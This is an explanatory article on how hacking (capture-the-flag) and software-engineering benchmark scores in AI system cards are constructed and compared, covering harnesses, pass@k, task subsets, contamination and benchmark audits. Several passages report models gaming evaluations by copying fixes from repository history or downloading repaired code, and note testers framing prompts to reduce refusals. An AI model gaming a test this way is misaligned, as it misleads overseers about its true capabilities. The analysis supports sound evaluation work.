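# Capture-the-flag and software engineering scores across frontier AI model releases, 2023 to 2026

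## What do the two kinds of test measure, and how is a published score made?

Companies usually publish a document of test results when they release a new language model. OpenAI and Anthropic call this document a system card, and Google DeepMind calls it a model card. Two kinds of test in these documents measure the model's skill with computers. In the first, the model has to break into a small system built for the test. In the second, it has to repair or extend real software. Developers publish hacking results mainly as evidence about risk, since a model that can attack systems without help could be used by criminals as well as security staff. Coding results are evidence of usefulness, though OpenAI has also reported them under a separate risk category called "AI self-improvement", the risk that models might take over the work of AI researchers.

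Both kinds of score are percentages. Whether it makes sense to compare them depends on what the model had to do in each test, how many tries it had and what counted as success.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security exercise in which the solver must exploit or analyse a prepared system to recover a hidden string, called the flag. Universities, security companies, government bodies and clubs run competitions in which teams of people race to solve them. The format suits automatic testing because a program can check whether the submitted string matches the flag.

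OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists five categories of capture-the-flag challenges. In a web challenge, the flag is on a machine that runs vulnerable software and can be reached only over a network. In reverse engineering, the solver studies a finished program to work out how it behaves and where it is weak. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", the solver looks for inputs that make a running program reveal the flag. In a cryptography challenge, the flag is either encrypted or behind a remote system that uses cryptography. The "miscellaneous" category covers everything else, from general problem-solving to unusual security techniques.

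Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the public set that appears most often in the following sections. It contains 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and covers forensics as well as the five categories above. Each challenge consists of a short description, some starter files, often a server to attack, and a program that checks the flag. The model works inside a container running Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security work. It issues a command, reads the output, and decides on the next command until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. The team also wrote a solution script for each challenge to make sure it can be solved.

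Cybench measures a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition, whereas other sets rely on points that the organisers assigned before anyone had tried the challenge. First solve times in Cybench range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. When Zhang and colleagues tested models in 2024, none working without hints solved a challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes. They also split the challenges into subtasks, each with a question and answer ("Which file contains the account credentials?"), so the set yields three scores: the share of flags recovered without guidance, the share recovered after working through the subtasks, and the average share of subtasks answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5%, 15.0% and 43.9% respectively. A Cybench figure not labelled "unguided" or "subtask" is therefore ambiguous,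 although developers generally mean the unguided score.

OpenAI built its own set, also from challenges that others had made public, and kept those that came with a working environment. One in-house security expert judged whether each challenge called for high-school, collegiate or professional knowledge, whereas Cybench rates difficulty by how long people took to solve a challenge. At the upper two levels, OpenAI requires solutions to chain at least two exploitation steps and go beyond copied textbook examples. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card of July 2025, the set had over 100 challenges across the three levels. By February 2026 OpenAI reported only the professional level, because models had become too good at the other two for those results to be informative. Outsiders also have more difficulty checking OpenAI's results. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2024 that the set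 was not open-source and that other parties could not readily run it.

Neither set shows whether a model could carry out a real attack. OpenAI says CTF challenges test pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills, but not the planning and adaptation of a whole campaign. So it also uses cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack.

### Repairing a real repository

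Most of the coding tests in system cards follow a design that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a pull request if the project had accepted it and it both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after the change and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

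In each task the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's complete code from before the fix, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It has to return a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The programmers' own fixes change only about 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the work is finding where to make the change. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) notes that the issue text can leave the root cause of the fault unstated, so it may not help much with that search.

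The evaluator grades a patch with tests that the model has not seen. It applies the patch to the old code, adds the tests that the programmers wrote for their own fix, and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests show whether the fault has gone, and pass-to-pass tests show whether everything else still works. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that under the official procedure a single failed test in either group makes the attempt a failure, so a patch that repairs half of the fault gets no credit. OpenAI's Monorepo-Bench also uses hidden tests, to grade changes to a large, unpublished internal repository.

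Developers today mostly publish scores from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers checked, or from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Both have a history of repairs and replacements.

### Common ground and differences

Both kinds of task require many of the same abilities. The model reads unfamiliar code, runs commands and adjusts to the results, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* that CTF challenges exercise many of the skills behind automated program analysis and repair. They included only models that can process at least 250,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, because terminal output, plans and earlier actions pile up during a long challenge. The software for running the tests also overlaps. Meta ran the hacking tests in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) with a simple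 agent modelled on Mini-SWE-agent, a tool for coding tasks. Given this overlap, one would expect a model that improves at one kind of task to improve at the other.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) and software engineering scores might not rise together. A programmer's issue describes a symptom to fix, whereas nobody tells the CTF solver where the weakness is. Some challenges depend on a single insight. The hardest Cybench challenge requires the solver to combine several cryptographic observations, and in 2024 no model completed it, even with subtasks as guidance. Long practice on ordinary code may do little to help with such a task. Safety training also makes the scores diverge, because developers teach models to decline harmful hacking requests but have no reason to teach them to decline bug reports.

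The two also differ in what the solver knows at the end, which matters a good deal for scoring. A solver who recovers a flag can generally tell that it is the flag, but one who submits a patch does not know what the hidden tests will check.

### The choices behind a percentage

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a score as the output of a chain of stages: selecting the data, writing the prompt, setting the conditions under which the model runs, extracting and grading the answers, and combining the grades into one number. A change at any stage can change the score even if the model stays the same. In the paper's audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, the largest effects exceeded 80 percentage points. One benchmark's software was set to stop at the first line break, which cut off the answers of a model that produced a line break first.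 Correcting this raised the model's score by 85.9 points. Under one standardised procedure, nine of ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. The audited benchmarks consist of written questions and answers. A CTF flag leaves less room for errors in extracting the answer, but all the other stages still affect the score.

**Tasks.** Scores for the same named test can come from different sets of tasks. OpenAI's 2025 system cards report SWE-bench Verified scores on the 477 of 500 tasks that ran properly on its own infrastructure. For similar reasons, in February 2026 OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on web applications. It made a larger change in July 2025, when it rebuilt its CTF set with more recent challenges and removed trivial ones. It warned that the new scores were "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards,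 as models did roughly 30–50% worse on the new set.

The **harness** is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its context. Zhang and colleagues tested different harnesses on the same 40 challenges, allowing three attempts. With their standard agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored 17.5%. With a fuller terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%, a gap of four challenges. Coding scores also depend on the harness. In the original SWE-bench experiment, Claude 2 had no tools and saw only files selected by a search program, and it resolved 1.96% of the issues. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the programmers had edited, it resolved 4.8%.

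Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, tools and attempts to bring out what a model can do, and a low score may reflect too little of it. In an early evaluation on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges, Phuong and colleagues found low performance and concluded that models had little ability to exploit systems. Abramovich and colleagues then reached 72%, which they credited to a new harness. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports that a simple prompting strategy solved many of the challenges in one or two turns, and calls the models' hacking skills "underelicited". OpenAI routinely cautions that its 2025 CTF results are probably lower bounds. Reading what happened in the runs is one way to find out whether a low score reflects the model or the set-up, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes for nine models on 71 CTF tasks.

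**Limits.** Testers limit how long a model can work on each task. In the main Cybench experiment, the model had 15 steps and could read 6,000 tokens at a time. Meta gave its models 15 minutes per attempt and found that longer runs brought almost no further successes. Outside testers have raised their limits considerably. Pattern Labs allowed 50 turns per challenge when it tested GPT-5 for OpenAI in August 2025, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex six months later. Some recent models also use compaction, which summarises earlier work so that the model can continue beyond one context window. Scores can also vary with the verbosity setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card. OpenAI ran the card's tests at the model's maximum verbosity, but the SWE-bench figure in its launch announcement came from a medium setting.

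**Grading.** Most CTF sets give a model full credit for finding the flag and none for partial progress. Al-Kaswan and colleagues instead broke ten challenges into checkpoints, such as finding a service or obtaining a first foothold. The best of ten moderately priced models completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. No agent had recovered a final flag in their preliminary tests, so all-or-nothing scores there would have been zero. A CTF score can therefore jump when a model that could already complete most of the steps learns the last one. Code is graded with hidden tests, which check only what their writers thought of. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the programmers' own fix under additional tests. CTF models may also be able to look up answers, since the challenges are public and players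 post solutions online. OpenAI therefore focused its July 2025 comparison on runs without web browsing, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues filtered known solutions out of the search results.

**Refusals.** A model that declines a task scores zero on it unless the tester decides otherwise. Zhang and colleagues encountered refusals while first trying out prompts, so they told the models that they were security experts doing an assessment. After that, only the two Claude models still refused at times. Meta saw a milder form in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which sometimes gave general advice about a challenge without attempting it. Meta thinks this may have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hardest Cybench challenges. The clearest example of how large the effect can get comes from biology, where SecureBio ran agent tests on GPT-5. The version with safeguards refused every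 prompt, while a version without them scored 0.975 on one of the tasks. In the biology part of its February 2026 card, OpenAI writes that it counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its description of the CTF runs contains no such rule.

Two further problems, contamination and saturation, grow with the age of a test. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. To limit it, Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions. Nearly half of their challenges appeared after December 2023, when the training data of all but one of the models they tested ended. That protection no longer holds for models trained since. They cite a result from another CTF collection, in which a Claude 3 model beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of a student competition but scored no points on the 2023 finals,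 held after its training data ended. The sharp drop suggests contamination, although the 2023 challenges may simply have been harder. Tests built on code from public repositories carry the same risk, so Monorepo-Bench, which uses internal code, has some value as a check.

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. By July 2025, OpenAI had stopped reporting results on 18 coding questions from its job interviews for this reason. Flat scores on a saturated test don't show whether models have stopped improving.

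### Attempts and the pass@k formula

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a challenge on one try and fail on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times. The pass@k score is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

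Chen and colleagues also supplied the formula that testers now use. A tester makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts c successes. The estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one succeeded, and the score for the whole test is the average over all tasks. It is tempting to take the measured success rate p and calculate 1 − (1−p)^k instead, but Chen and colleagues prove that this shortcut is biased.

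OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each CTF challenge and reports pass@12. If the model succeeds in only one attempt, 455 of the 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts from the 16 leave out the successful one, so the pass@12 estimate is 1 − 455/1,820, or 75%. The pass@1 estimate from the same attempts is 1/16, or 6.25%.

| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 75% |
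| 2 | 12.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 18.75% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% |

A challenge's score on this measure depends almost entirely on whether the model ever solves it. Two successes in 16 tries count nearly as much as 16.

The estimate is also rather unstable. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says the formula requires independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts for values of k up to 100. Sixteen attempts are few for k = 12, and a single lucky success raises a challenge's score from 0 to 75%. OpenAI encountered this problem in its cyber range, where ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at one scenario in July 2025. A month later, the same model succeeded once in 30 attempts. A model with a true success rate of one in 30 would fail all 16 attempts more than half the time.

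It is also unclear how OpenAI calculates its figure. Its cards describe the metric as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one complete attempt. This may mean the standard formula, or it could mean that OpenAI picks the 12 most successful of the 16 attempts. In the second case, a single success among the 16 gives 100%, so the metric is equivalent to pass@16. For a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts, the score would be about 46% under the first reading and 56% under the second. The cards of July 2025, August 2025 and February 2026 use the same wording, so scores from those releases are probably comparable with one another, though not with another laboratory's pass@12.

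Coding results normally use pass@1. In its 2025 cards, OpenAI ran each SWE-bench task four times and averaged the results, which makes the measurement steadier without giving the model a second chance. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who already knows the tests pick the best of k answers. A programmer with 12 candidate patches has no such oracle, and OpenAI chose pass@1 because it argues that a model should also make its change without knowing the tests. An attacker does have a kind of oracle, because the attacker can see whether an attack worked. Meta defends its use of pass@10 on Cybench by saying that real attackers have several opportunities. But failed attacks can alert the defender, and OpenAI reports pass@1 on CVE-Bench partly because repeated attempts are easier to detect.

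Reporting pass@1 for coding and pass@12 for CTF distorts the comparison, although each choice is defensible on its own. Suppose a model's chance of success per attempt is 5% on every task in both tests, and its successor's is 10%. The coding score rises by five points, while the CTF score rises from about 46% to 72%, or 26 points. On a chart, the successor would seem to have improved much more at hacking than at coding, although its underlying improvement was identical. At higher success rates, the distortion reverses. If the chance per attempt rises from 50% to 60%, the coding score gains ten points, but the CTF score can barely rise because it is already above 99.9%.

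A headline pass@1 score is not enough to calculate pass@12, or the reverse. A model with a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any attempt has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@12 of 72%. A model that always solves the same 10% of challenges and never solves the rest scores 10% on both. If it improved to solve 30% reliably, and still none of the others, it would score 30% on both, which is triple the first model's pass@1 but less than half its pass@12. Such a clean split is unlikely in practice, but whether a score rises or falls from one model to the next can still depend on k, the number of attempts.

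### Series breaks and comparable pairs

In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven of the 40 challenges in Cybench, or 17.5%, with one attempt of 15 steps per challenge. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, got the same score in Meta's tests with ten attempts of 15 minutes each. Both runs were unguided and used the same challenges, but the equal scores don't show which model is better at hacking because the number of attempts and the limit on each attempt differed.

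A series break is a change in the task set, number of attempts or harness that makes scores before and after it incomparable. A comparable pair is two releases from one developer scored on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and an equivalent harness. Only a comparable pair supports a claim that a developer's newer model did better or worse than its older one.

The conditions apply as follows:

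- The tasks must be the same down to the subset. A score on 477 SWE-bench tasks does not pair with one on 500.
- Both scores must use the same k, and an average over several tries does not pair with the best of several tries.
- An equivalent harness gives both models the same kinds of tools, the same access to the web and the same stated limits. Small differences in the wording of a prompt do not break a pair. A feature that only one of the models had, such as compaction, does.
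- A model with its safeguards switched off does not pair with one that refuses.

Developers often leave some of these conditions unstated. When one document charts two models together and mentions no difference in treatment, it is reasonable to assume that the developer tested them the same way, so their scores can be compared. Scores from separate documents can be compared only if both documents state matching conditions. If one document doesn't state the number of attempts or the harness, its score is still a record of what the developer published, but it can't be used to calculate a difference between the models.

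When a test changes, a developer can retest an older model under the new conditions so that its score can be compared with a newer model's. In July 2025, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on the rebuilt CTF set alongside ChatGPT agent. Those three results are comparable with each other, but not with results in the earlier system cards. Scores from different developers are never comparable, because each developer runs its own harness. A tester can rank several companies' models by running them all in one harness, as Meta did with four open-weight models, but the ranking holds only for that harness.

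Checking whether hacking and coding scores rose together requires two pairs of comparable scores for the same two releases, one pair from a CTF set and one from a coding set. Where both pairs exist, whether each score rose or fell is more reliable evidence than the size of the change. The sizes are hard to interpret without accounting for the number of attempts and how close each test is to its ceiling.

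## How did the software engineering tests change between releases?

In 2023, developers usually demonstrated a new model's programming ability with its score on HumanEval, the 164 short problems on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex. Each problem asks for a single function. Jimenez and colleagues objected that such problems are self-contained and need only a few lines of code, whereas fixing real software may require searching a large project and working out how its parts interact. They published SWE-bench in October 2023 as a more realistic test. Developers moved to SWE-bench Verified after August 2024, and later added SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Scores from before and after each change of test are not directly comparable, and developers also changed task subsets, harnesses and prompts between these changes.

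### The original SWE-bench

Claude 2's 1.96% was the best result in the first experiment, in which a keyword search program called BM25 chose the files that each model saw. With a limit of 27,000 tokens of code, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2's score fell to 1.22% when Jimenez and colleagues raised the limit from 13,000 tokens to 50,000, apparently because the model could not find the faulty lines among so much other code. When they showed it only the lines that the programmers had edited, with 15 lines on either side, it resolved 5.93% of the tasks.

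Better harnesses soon made a much larger difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, with an early search-based set-up and 28.3% with a later harness called CodeR. Because scores could rise tenfold with no change of model, most scores from this period can't show how much the models themselves improved. One exception is a comparison by Jimenez and colleagues, who ran two models with the same search program. Claude 2 resolved 1.97% of the full set and Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.79%.

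### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how well its models could work without supervision, and found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user complains that a program ignores a setting. The hidden test requires the repaired program to print a warning in the exact words the programmers had agreed on in a discussion that the model never sees.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers, who checked 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI excluded it if any of them raised a serious objection. The developers objected to the tests for 61.1% of the tasks and to the problem description for 38.3%. In all, OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the tasks they checked. It then built the set of 500 from the remainder, taking as many long tasks as it could and choosing the others at random.

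GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set was easier partly because it had fewer long tasks. Developers estimated that under 10% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with about 22% in the original. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, which suggests that the original set had lowered scores by including tasks that no one could reasonably solve.

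### Which of the 500 tasks?

Even after August 2024, some SWE-bench Verified scores covered fewer than the full 500 tasks. The research group Epoch AI lists some of these variants on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic used all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484 in its own test runs. Testers usually leave out tasks for technical reasons, such as a test that needs internet access or an old version of a project that no longer installs properly.

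OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% and names the 23 omitted tasks. On 477 tasks, that is about 357 solved. If the omitted tasks count as failures, the score becomes

0.749 × 477 / 500 = 71.5%

If GPT-5 had solved all 23, its score would be 76.1%. The lower figure is a worst case, because OpenAI excluded the tasks for not running reliably, which is weak evidence of how hard they are. Epoch AI excluded 16 tasks of its own, and found that at least one model had solved 11 of them in an earlier set of runs. It calculated that removing the 16 would change GPT-5 mini's score on another leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

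The omission matters very little when comparing OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes the 477 tasks as a fixed subset for all its SWE-bench runs. GPT-5 led o3 by 5.8 points on that subset, and counting the missing tasks as failures for both models reduces the lead to 5.5. Comparisons across companies are less reliable. InfoQ (2025) gives Claude Opus 4 a score of 72.5%, which falls between the lowest and highest scores GPT-5 could have had on the full set. The missing tasks alone therefore make it uncertain which model would have scored higher, and the different harnesses add to that uncertainty.

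### One model, several scores

Harnesses and repeated attempts usually change a score by more than the missing tasks do. The table shows how far three models' scores moved.

| Model and test | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Verified | Anthropic, average of 10 trials | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Verified | Anthropic, parallel attempts | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Verified | Vals AI, mini-SWE-agent | 70.0% |
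| GPT-5.5, Verified | Vals AI, mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Verified | Vals AI, Codex | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.5, Verified | Vals AI, Factory | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4, Pro | CAIS, Terminus-2 | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4, Pro | CAIS, Codex | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4, Pro | OpenAI's reported score | 57.7% |

The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from *Claude Sonnet 5*, a comparison by the software vendor Verdent, and from the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard by Vals AI, an independent testing company. Vals AI runs most models in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that provides only a command line and that SWE-bench's developers describe as 100 lines of Python. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets its lowest score in this simple harness, but GPT-5.5 scores higher in it than in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product.

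OpenAI's models score higher on SWE-bench Pro in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, a plain command-line harness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, ran every model in Terminus-2 for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Codex added about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and about 25 for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, more than the 53.4% that Anthropic reported. It is ahead of GPT-5.4 in CAIS's runs but behind it in the companies' own figures. Because the effect of the harness differs so much between models, no standard correction can convert scores from one harness to another.

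Testers can also raise scores with parallel attempts, in which the model produces several solutions and a second program picks one to submit. Anthropic describes this program as an internal scoring model, according to Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*. The program has no access to the hidden tests and may choose badly, so the result is not a pass@k score. *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of notes on those models, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.7% without the method and 70.3% with it. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4%, according to Beebom's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark*. Interconnects called the presentation of the higher scores "arguably misleading" because users could not get the version of the model that produced them.

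Changes to the prompt usually matter less, but they can change which of two close scores is higher. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 81.42%, and notes that Anthropic had modified the prompt for Opus 4.6. Anthropic later reported 80.8% for Opus 4.6 in a comparison with Mythos Preview, which is slightly below the Opus 4.5 score.

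Outside testers change their methods too. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits at the same time, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models and now leaves the older results out of its main chart.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best reported score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI ran o3 on the tasks 64 times and selected 138 that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers then reviewed each of these tasks.

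They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the solution that a programmer could reasonably have handled differently. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct repair that calls the function something else fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that the description had not requested. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that repaired three. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

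The 82 flawed tasks OpenAI found are 16.4% of the full set. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed, based partly on the fact that three people had already checked each one. OpenAI's figure is better supported because its reviewers could see where a strong model kept failing. It is also a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

Tests can also be too lenient, and an audit of tasks that models often fail is unlikely to reveal this. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI testing organisation METR recruited four maintainers to review patches that had passed. The maintainers came from three of the projects, which account for 95 of the 500 tasks. They judged many of the patches not good enough to accept.

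OpenAI's second finding was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned this from the project's release notes, so it could pass a test that someone working only from the description would probably fail.

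OpenAI then tested for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for up to 15 turns on each task. All three reproduced parts of some original problems or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash Preview supplied details from both the description and the fix when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed some in its questions, but OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The examples are convincing evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score.

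OpenAI stopped reporting the test and urged other developers to do the same.

### How did later models score 97%?

A model that solved every task except the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty would score 83.6%. Vals AI's leaderboard for 1 September 2026 lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

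One explanation is that models memorised the solutions. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests expect, so contamination helps most on these tasks. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data.

But a flawed task can still be solvable. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. OpenAI also conceded that a model might guess a name like `get_annotation`. Stronger models are probably better at guessing what a project's programmers would have done, particularly if they study the surrounding code first.

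A model may also look up the answer during the test. CAIS found that models with a command line, including those in mini-SWE-agent, can sometimes recover the fix from a project's stored history or download the repaired version. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks internet access to prevent this. Vals AI says it runs the test in isolated cloud sandboxes, but its description of the method doesn't mention either precaution.

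Vals AI's results by difficulty make it less likely that programming skill was still the main limit on these scores. GPT-5.2 solved 89% of the tasks that should take a person under 15 minutes, but only 38% of those that should take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the short tasks and all 45 that should take more than an hour. DeepSeek's results are what we would expect if the model had memorised solutions or could look them up. They could equally come from a model that was skilled enough to solve every sound task and failed only where the tests were faulty. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation matters most, but contamination very likely contributed.

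### Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also examines whether memorisation could explain the difference.

According to an online summary of the card, Anthropic had a Claude model read each patch and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that it came from memory. Exact copies of the original code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, but similarities any competent programmer would produce did not count. A separate check used fixed rules to search for copied comments. If either check flagged a task for any model, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score. At a probability threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, depending on the test.

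Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold. At 0.7, its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three SWE-bench versions that Anthropic checked. On Verified, the lead was originally 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not a primary explanation for the improvement, and said that the model made similar gains on internal tests that were not in any training data.

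This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at programming than Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence that 93.9% accurately measures its ability. A model can remember a parameter's name from release notes, as GPT-5.2 did, and write a patch with little copied text for the filter to detect. Mythos Preview must also have passed more than 50 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed in an average run, and the analysis does not explain how. Anthropic's results suggest that the model had memorised some of the harder problems, since its pass rate held steady as the filter let more suspect tasks back in, while the older models' rates fell.

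Anthropic relied on filtering for SWE-bench, but new versions of the tasks would be a stronger check for memorisation. *Section 6*, another summary of the card, describes how Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a test of reading charts. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on altered versions. A model relying on memorised answers should have done worse on the altered set.

### SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench

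OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for Verified. The data company Scale AI had released it in September 2025 to provide longer tasks with less contamination. Codesota, a site that catalogues AI tests, puts its size at 1,865 problems from 41 projects. Scale AI keeps some of the problems private, and the 731 public ones use Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. When OpenAI ran its contamination test on the public problems, it found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

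A day after the recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested change. In one task, the tests required the wrong answer because Scale AI had taken them from a version of the project in which its programmers had not yet corrected a mistake.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the full set), while engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the full set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

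OpenAI also says that frontier models' scores on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 144 failures, fewer than the number of broken tasks by either count. Some of the broken tasks are easier because their tests accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the set. About 180 broken tasks have other faults, so the best model passed at least 36 of them, even if all its failures were in that group. As with Verified, it could have passed them through good guesses, memory or looking up the fix.

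The starting figure of 23.3% is also doubtful. nilenso's *Reference Tables*, which cover 1,460 recorded attempts, list scores on 730 of the tasks for two 2025 models, 36.3% for GPT-5 and 43.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a better harness, the starting score would have been well above 23.3%, so some of the 57-point gain probably came from changes in how testers ran the models. Copying may also have contributed to the gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

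Terminal-Bench tests a broader skill, which Tessl, a software company, describes as operating in real command-line environments. Claude Opus 4 scored 43.2% on it in 2025. Developers later adopted a second version, Terminal-Bench 2.0, so newer scores aren't directly comparable with older ones. Time limits also have a large effect. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's results, reports 82% under the normal limits and 92.1% under relaxed ones. The extra time added 10.1 points, more than the 6.7 points between the model's 82% and the 75.3% that the summary lists for GPT-5.4.

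### Which parts of the coding record are still usable?

HumanEval scores can show whether a developer's models improved at writing short functions, as long as the number of attempts stayed the same. They can't be combined with SWE-bench scores into one series. Original SWE-bench scores are useful for comparing two models only if the same tester ran both in the same way.

SWE-bench Verified is most useful for comparing releases from August 2024 to the end of 2025, when developers reported scores between about 33% and 81%. A model could reach any of these scores without passing a flawed task. Contamination may have inflated them, a risk OpenAI warned of when it launched the test. Still, if two scores are comparable and the later release's is several points higher, that is reasonable evidence that it was better at this kind of work. Vals AI provides an outside check by testing models in a common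 harness, where GPT-5 scored 69.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8%.

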